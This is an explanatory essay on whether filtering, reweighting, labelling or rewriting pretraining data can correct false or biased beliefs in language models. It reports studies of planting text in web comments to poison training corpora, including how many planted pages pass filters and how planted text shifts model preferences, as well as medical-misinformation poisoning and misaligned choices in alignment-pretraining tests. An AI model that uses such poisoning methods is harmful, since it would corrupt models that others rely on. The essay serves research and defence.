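No published experiment seems to have filtered a pretraining corpus for factual accuracy and compared the result with a matched control. The nearest evidence comes from Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, who doubt that filtering is necessary. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), they trained models on samples of Common Crawl, either raw or after one of five common filters. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better with raw text if they trained for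 long enough.

The researchers estimate that training on the raw version of a 240-trillion-token archive would become better than training on a filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs, so filters will remain useful for some time.

The experiments mainly measured how well the models predicted other text, which doesn't show whether the models stated more falsehoods. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped the larger models, since such documents still show which words occur together. The researchers expect false statements, such as a wrong capital for France, to do real harm if they are frequent enough.

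To see how common such statements are, they searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5-mini classify them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0. Most of the documents did neither. These results are reassuring about exam subjects, but few people have a reason to spread wrong answers about genetics. A search for the myths in TruthfulQA might find a much larger share of documents that contradict the correct answer.

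### Can bad text be useful?

Removing bad text can also leave a model less able to recognise it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on a clean web corpus plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text constant. They then tried to make the models less toxic, either by steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it writes, or by training on pairs of better and worse answers. These are the toxicity scores on one test, where lower is better:

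| Training text | Before correction | After weak steering | After preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 27.5 |

Training with 4chan text made the uncorrected model worse but the corrected ones much better. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 4chan text, so that model had probably learned a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Larger shares of 4chan text reduced the benefit of steering.

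Li and colleagues did not test false claims. Toxic text usually has recognisable wording, which more examples can help a model learn, but a wrong date is written just like a right one. The result may therefore apply to conspiracy theories, which often have a distinctive style, but there is less reason to expect it to apply to plain factual errors.

O'Brien's team suggests that the two results differ because filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. If so, a developer should be able to filter out an obscure false claim but would have more trouble with a slant spread thinly over millions of pages. Nobody has tested this on slanted text. A developer could also remove articles that promote a myth and keep those that explain and refute it, but this requires a filter that can tell the two apart.

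### How much planted text gets through

Filters also have to catch text that people plant on purpose. Graf and colleagues simulated planting text in the comment sections of public web pages, then ran the pages through filters from Olmo 3. About 5.5 percent of the pages with planted comments passed every filter, compared with 7.2 percent of the pages with their original comments. The filters therefore rejected most of the pages for reasons other than the planted text.

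Many pages don't accept comments, and the software that extracts text from pages drops some comments. Allowing for both, the researchers estimate that someone who tried to comment on every page could get text into a corpus through about 0.13 percent of them. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of Olmo's documents, which is 0.067 percent.

Quality classifiers score whole pages, so a comment can pass the filter because the article above it is well written. Developers could score comments separately, or check for comments added since an earlier crawl.

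False or biased text that gets past a filter may have little lasting effect. When planted comparisons between companies made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, they shifted the preferences of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 19 points. After post-training, the shift was less than 3 points.

### Who decides what counts as good data?

So far, developers have mostly set their own standards for training text. China, the European Union and the United States now have rules that affect it in different ways:

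| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI, Article 7 | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Effective measures to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse | In force since August 15, 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Developers of high-risk systems that they train with data | Representative data, as free of errors as possible, and checks for harmful bias | Applies from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
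| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | A public summary of the training content | Applies to new models since August 2, 2025, and to older ones from August 2, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14319 | Federal agencies buying language models, and their suppliers through contracts | Truthful and ideologically neutral answers | Signed July 23, 2025 |

China's rule is the only one of these that requires the makers of ordinary chatbots to make their training data more truthful. Technical requirements published in 2024 added that developers should not collect data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or harmful. The best argument for this approach is that it applies before training, and inspectors can check a sample. But the rule also requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the government that enforces it also controls the press. A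 company could comply by deleting accurate reports of a protest and keeping the official denial.

The EU's bias rule depends on how a system will be used. It doesn't apply to a general chatbot unless someone uses the model in a high-risk system. A hiring tool, for example, needs data that represents the people who apply for jobs, which is easier to check than whether the whole web is accurate. The rule is also realistic, because it requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", but developers and regulators could end up arguing about how much checking is enough. The rule was due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment this year delayed it.

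The summaries required by Article 53 could help outsiders trace errors, as OpenAI's description of GPT-3's sources did for "vegetative electron microscopy". The European Commission's template asks large developers to list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. The Commission has been able to enforce the summary requirement since August 2026. Requiring disclosure also doesn't involve a government deciding what is true. But a list of domains doesn't show which pages survived filtering, how often the model saw them, or whether a machine manufacturer's website contained copied state news.

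The American order regulates only the output of models that the government buys. Its supporters can argue that this is the right approach, since an agency can test answers without access to a secret corpus, and companies can still sell other models to everyone else. But it is difficult to decide what counts as neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, so the government is choosing which slant suppliers must avoid.

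The order's neutrality principle also bars developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments in a model's answers. A developer whose model learned a slant from a newspaper archive might not violate that part of the rule, because the slant was unintentional.

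## Can reweighting, labelling or rewriting the data correct a model?

Instead of filtering out a doubtful document, developers can train a model on it less often, label it, or rewrite it. These methods lose less good text than filters do. But researchers developed most of them to raise benchmark scores or make training cheaper, and have rarely tested them on false claims.

### How often a model sees each source

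A source's mixture weight is its share of the training tokens. The weight and the source's size together determine the number of passes, meaning how many times the model goes through the source:

passes = mixture weight × total training tokens / tokens in the source

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists the figures for each source:

| Source | Tokens | Mixture weight | Passes by the formula | Passes as published |
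| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2, pages linked on Reddit | 19 billion | 22% | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Rounding could account for the differences between the last two columns, except in the WebText2 row.

OpenAI gave more weight to the sources it considered better. Wikipedia made up 0.6 percent of the available text but 3 percent of the training mix, so a Wikipedia sentence appeared in training about seven times as often as a sentence from Common Crawl. If every appearance had the same effect, one Wikipedia article correcting a myth would have offset about seven web pages repeating it. But the weight applied to everything in a source, so Wikipedia's mistakes were also repeated more often.

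### Calculating the weights with DoReMi

OpenAI set GPT-3's weights by judgement. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, introduced a way to calculate them:

1. Train a small reference model on the sources in their default proportions.
2. Train a second small model of the same size, called the proxy. At each step, measure its loss on every source and subtract the reference model's loss. Where the gap is large, raise the source's weight, which makes the proxy learn more from it.
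3. Average the weights over the whole of step 2 and train the large model with those averages.

The rule for changing the weights in step 2 is

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × gap)

where η sets the speed of change and was 1 in the experiments. The software counts negative gaps as zero, rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and mixes in a tiny equal share for every source so that none disappears. Suppose two sources each have a weight of 0.5, with gaps of 0.2 and 0. The first weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and the second stays at 0.5. After rescaling, they are 0.55 and 0.45.

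Using the gap between the two models' losses, instead of the loss itself, stops the method from favouring noise. Neither model can predict a list of random serial numbers, so the gap is small and the list gains no weight.

Xie and colleagues used proxies with 280 million parameters to choose weights for a model with 8 billion. On the Pile, the new weights raised average accuracy on five tasks by 6.5 percentage points, and the model matched the accuracy of the default mixture in 2.6 times fewer steps. These are some of the changes:

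| Part of the Pile | Default weight | DoReMi weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General web crawl | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| US court opinions (FreeLaw) | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 10.7% | 0.5% |

The large model predicted all 22 parts of the Pile better than before, including those given less weight. By the method's standard, cutting the medical papers to a twentieth of their earlier weight did no harm. But much of a medical paper is standard phrasing, so a model could get better at predicting these papers overall while losing rare facts.

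The calculation also doesn't distinguish true text from false. A myth that thousands of pages repeat in similar words is easy to learn, so a source full of such pages could gain weight until the proxy had learned the myth. The weights can also change with the proxy's size. With a proxy of one billion parameters, pages linked on Reddit gained the most weight, instead of the general web crawl.

### Weights chosen for benchmarks

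Many newer methods train a large number of small models on different mixtures and use the results to predict the best one. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the version developed for Olmo 3. For a corpus with 24 topics, it trains 75 models of 30 million parameters each by default. The researchers measure how much probability each model assigns to the correct answers on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and commonsense questions. They then fit a regression that predicts this score from the mixture, and solve for the mixture with the best predicted score, limiting how often any source can repeat. For an evolving set of sources, a model trained on their best mixture scored about 12 percent better than one trained on data sampled from each source in proportion to its size.

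Since the tasks have correct answers, this target is closer to truth than DoReMi's prediction loss. But a mixture that improves mathematics and code may not help a model resist myths. According to Ettinger and colleagues' token counts, Olmo 3 trained on its mathematical web pages about 4.5 times and on Wikipedia and Wikibooks about 0.7 times. The average for ordinary web pages was 0.55, so a sentence from Wikipedia had only about 1.2 times the weight of a sentence from the web, compared with seven times in GPT-3. Olmo's developers also repeat the web pages that their quality classifier rates highest, but that classifier doesn't judge accuracy.

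In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) show how much the weights given to data sources can depend on the choice of benchmark. In each of their trial mixtures, nearly every source was either at its maximum share or absent, which made it easier to separate the sources' effects. They then used a simple linear regression to score how much each source helped. When they optimised for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a story or set of instructions, the four topics that got their maximum share were health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content.

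That mixture is reasonable for a test about everyday activities, but nobody would choose it to make a model more truthful. The same procedure could use a set of common misconceptions as its target, and the scores would then show which kinds of sources make a model repeat them. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

### When extra weight makes no difference

Giving an accurate source more weight may have no effect if the weight is still too low. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and tested how many details the models could recall. Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the details when the biographies made up 30 percent of the text or less, but about 80 percent of them when the biographies made up 40 percent.

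More training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20 percent of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Training allocates that capacity to whatever reduces the average loss most, and below a certain share, learning the biographies reduces it less than learning general web text does.

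Larger models have lower thresholds, so these percentages don't apply to commercial systems. The result also concerns facts that appear nowhere else in the corpus, whereas web pages repeat much of what is in Wikipedia. Still, the result is a reason to distrust small trial models. If one is too small to learn anything from a reference work, the regression will show no benefit from including that work, even if a large model would learn a lot from it.

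The models learned better from a small share of biographies in the training data when only some of the biographies were included, so that each appeared more often. Adding shorter rewordings of the same facts also helped. Both changes should work just as well for false statements, since neither depends on whether a biography is true.

### Tags that separate useful text from junk

Labelling adds information about each kind of text without changing how much of it there is. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the simplest version, which adds a special token to the start of every useful document. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of information about them a model could store. When the biographies were repeated often enough, a model could store about 2 bits per parameter.

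They then made seven-eighths of the training text junk. After 100 appearances of each useful fact, the model had stored only a twentieth as much useful information as a model trained without junk. With the special token in front of the useful documents, it stored half as much as the junk-free model, and after 300 appearances the junk no longer reduced the amount stored. The model could learn that the token marked useful text only from the repetition of the tagged biographies.

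The junk consisted of biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom the model never saw. It didn't contradict the useful text, so the experiment measures wasted capacity rather than the effect of errors. When the junk repeated the same 1,000 people, it did no damage even without tags. A widespread myth is also repeated often, but it competes directly with the correct answer.

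### Web addresses as labels

Most web text already comes with a label, the address of the site. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's name in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training. They left it out for the last 10 percent so that the finished model would also work without it. They didn't train the model to predict the name itself.

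A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens had the same average score on ten benchmarks as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Replacing each site's name with a random string worked just as well, so the model benefited from knowing which documents came from the same site and didn't need to recognise a name like Wikipedia's.

Of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, comes closest to a test on false claims. The score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 percent with site names, but this is weak evidence that they make a model more truthful. With 817 questions, a difference of 3.3 points could be due to chance, and the researchers trained only one model per condition. Stricter document selection and longer training also each raised the score to 37.8 percent.

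Developers can also use the labels to steer the finished model. The model answered 60.9 percent of a set of commonsense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, compared with 53.6 percent when the prompt began with the address of 4chan. Putting Wikipedia's address first made toxic text less likely. A developer could use an address to ask for answers like those of a reliable source, but the answers would then include that source's mistakes.

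A site's name is a poor guide to the origin of text copied from elsewhere. Waight's team found Chinese state news copied on the sites of machine manufacturers, and a tag with the manufacturer's name would not help a model recognise it.

### Training on good and bad labels

A label can also record a judgement about the text. In conditional training, a classifier scores every sentence in the corpus, and the developer uses the score to put a "good" or "bad" marker before the sentence. The model learns to predict each kind of sentence after its marker. When people use the model, the software starts the text with the "good" marker.

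Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared conditional training with ordinary training, filtering and three other methods. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce toxic language, personal information and badly formatted computer code. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and offered the best balance between reducing toxicity and preserving general ability. Filtering did better only at reducing badly formatted code. Adding the markers during pretraining reduced toxicity much more than adding them afterwards.

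Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods first among the flaws that models copy from the internet, but they didn't test their method, conditional training, on falsehoods. The method needs a program that can score each sentence, and such programs exist for insults, phone numbers and code style. Building a program that could reliably score any sentence for truth would require solving much of the problem first. Conditional training could still work for narrower errors that software can check, such as wrong arithmetic or outdated statutes.

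None of these three studies tested labels on text that makes false claims. The best evidence that such labels could work is still Krasheninnikov's toy experiment, in which models learned more from definitions whose tag had previously been reliable.

### Adding favourable text

Developers can also outweigh bad text by adding good text. In the alignment pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, and the rate stayed at 9 percent after post-training.

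The researchers also tried deleting most discussion of AI, which affected 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents. The resulting base model made misaligned choices 31 percent of the time, so adding good examples worked much better than removing text. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and explains its reasons for rejecting it, much like an article that states a myth and refutes it.

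The researchers wrote an average of about 2,800 favourable documents for each test question, based on similar scenarios, so the model might have learned only those scenarios. To check, they also tested it on 1,503 textbook questions for which they had written no documents. Misaligned choices on these fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the change extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

It also didn't require a full new training run. Adding 500 million tokens of favourable text in a short final stage led to 15.2 percent misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when the text was present throughout. (These figures come from a different version of the test than the 9 percent above.)

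Average benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 points. For the model with favourable text throughout, scores on two of the seven benchmarks fell by 11 points, which is more than the paper's phrase "minimal safety tax" suggests. The added text also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which harmful behaviour learned from narrow training spreads to other subjects.

The experiment shows that added text can shift a model's disposition, at least on questions with two options. It is less clear whether added text can correct factual errors. Slocum's team needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant one fact, about as many as Tice and colleagues wrote per scenario. Developers could produce that many documents for each of a few hundred dangerous medical myths, but not for every error in a corpus.

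### Rewriting web pages

A language model can also reword the corpus before another model trains on it. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini and colleagues (2024) had a model paraphrase web pages in several styles, such as a Wikipedia article or a list of questions and answers. Training on the paraphrases and the originals together was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone. *Safety Pretraining* has a model rewrite harmful pages so that they explain the harm.

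Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve what a page says, so it also preserves the page's errors. Models tend to favour claims in formal prose, so a forum post about a miracle cure might even have more influence after a model rewrites it as an encyclopedia entry.

Rewriting can correct errors in the data only if the rewriting model can identify which claims are wrong, and that model was trained on a similar corpus. Its mistakes would also be more consistent than those of the original writers. If one model changes a date to the same wrong date on a thousand pages, it replaces scattered errors with a single consistent error, which is easier for the next model to learn.

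### Musk's proposal for Grok

In June 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain the model on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data contain far too much garbage. Days earlier, he had called one of Grok's answers about political violence in the United States false and blamed it on legacy media. He also asked X users to supply "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant claims that are politically incorrect but true.

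xAI released Grok 4 that July without publishing its training text, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had rewritten any of it. The day before the release, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, which xAI blamed on a change to its instructions and not on the underlying model. Users then noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. Instructions and retrieval can explain both episodes, so they reveal little about what a rewritten corpus would do.

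In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, with about 885,000 articles. Some were close copies of Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that Grokipedia was more likely than Wikipedia to cite sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. Grokipedia's articles are on the public web, where other developers' crawlers can collect them.

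The best argument for Musk's plan is that corpora contain errors a capable model could fix. It could correct "vegetative electron microscopy" in a badly scanned article by checking the original page, and nobody would object. Disputed subjects are harder. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus compared the plan to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and accused Musk of wanting to make history fit his own views. Whatever Musk's motives, the plan would let one company decide what counts as an error in text that others wrote, and readers would have no list of the changes.

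Rewriting also destroys evidence. A model can learn that a claim is disputed from disagreement between sources, and that a rule is outdated from the date of the judgment that states it. Researchers trace errors by searching for exact phrases, which a rewrite would remove. Keeping the original next to each correction, with the reason for the change, would preserve much of this evidence but require more storage and training.

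### Removing gender bias from legal models

Some researchers leave the text unchanged and correct what a model has learned from it. In *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022) trained word embeddings on legal documents and legislation from several countries, measured the gender bias in the embeddings, and applied a method to neutralise it. They then used the corrected embeddings in other language tasks and found that the words had kept their meanings.

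The best-known method of this kind, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016, finds the direction in which words like "he" and "she" differ and removes it from words that should be neutral:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here w is the embedding of a word such as "lawyer", g is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction, and w · g is the component of w along g. After the subtraction, that component is zero.

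Other directions can still carry the same information. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) criticised such methods because words that had leaned towards one gender still clustered together after the correction. A legal program could therefore recover the association from neighbouring words even if a standard bias test no longer detected it.

Bozdağ, Sevim and Koç (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Legal Contextualized Language Models*, moved from embeddings to models based on BERT. They measured bias with template sentences containing the names of crimes, then tried to reduce the bias by training the models further on a corpus from the European Court of Human Rights. They tested the corrected models on LexGLUE, a collection of legal language tasks, and concluded that the models had kept their knowledge of legal language.

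Both studies measured associations between words. Neither used a test like JudiFair's to check whether a corrected model would give men and women the same sentence for the same crime. It might not, since Baksi's team found that changing a pretrained model had little effect on the bias of a classifier built from it. Correcting too thoroughly could also do harm, because sex is legally relevant in some cases, such as those about pregnancy discrimination.

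### Checking answers against a medical knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues, who poisoned models with medical misinformation, also tested a defence that leaves both the corpus and the model unchanged. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the known relations between them. The defence breaks a model's answer into simple claims, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes", and flags any claim it can't match in the graph as possible misinformation.

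The check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7 percent. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught (R) with the share of flags that are correct (P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P works out to about 80 percent, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. Harmful answers are presumably rarer in ordinary use than in the test, so false alarms would make up a larger share of flags there.

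The method suits claims that fit in a database entry. It would have trouble with answers that mislead by omission. The graph must also be correct, and one compiled in 2010 might well have listed the race adjustment for kidney function as correct. But an outdated entry in a graph is easy to find and change, unlike an error in a model's weights.

The table compares the methods by what they can correct, what they cost and how good the evidence is:

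| Method | What it can correct | Cost | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture weights | The balance between whole sources | Small trial models, from two to hundreds | Strong for benchmark scores, none for false claims |
| Source tags and web addresses | Poor learning from useful text mixed with junk | Almost nothing | Good for efficiency, very weak for truthfulness |
| Good and bad markers | Flaws that software can score sentence by sentence | Scoring the whole corpus | Good for toxicity in small models, untested on falsehoods |
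| Added text | Dispositions, and perhaps a limited number of beliefs | Thousands of documents per topic, and 2 to 4 benchmark points | Fairly strong for behaviour, from one run per version |
| Rewritten text | Poor form, missing context and errors the rewriting model can recognise | Running a model over the corpus | Good for efficiency, none for accuracy |
| Debiasing legal models | Measured gender associations | Low | Weak, because nobody tested legal decisions |
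| Knowledge-graph check | False medical claims in answers, though not in the model | Building and updating the graph | Fairly good, from one study |
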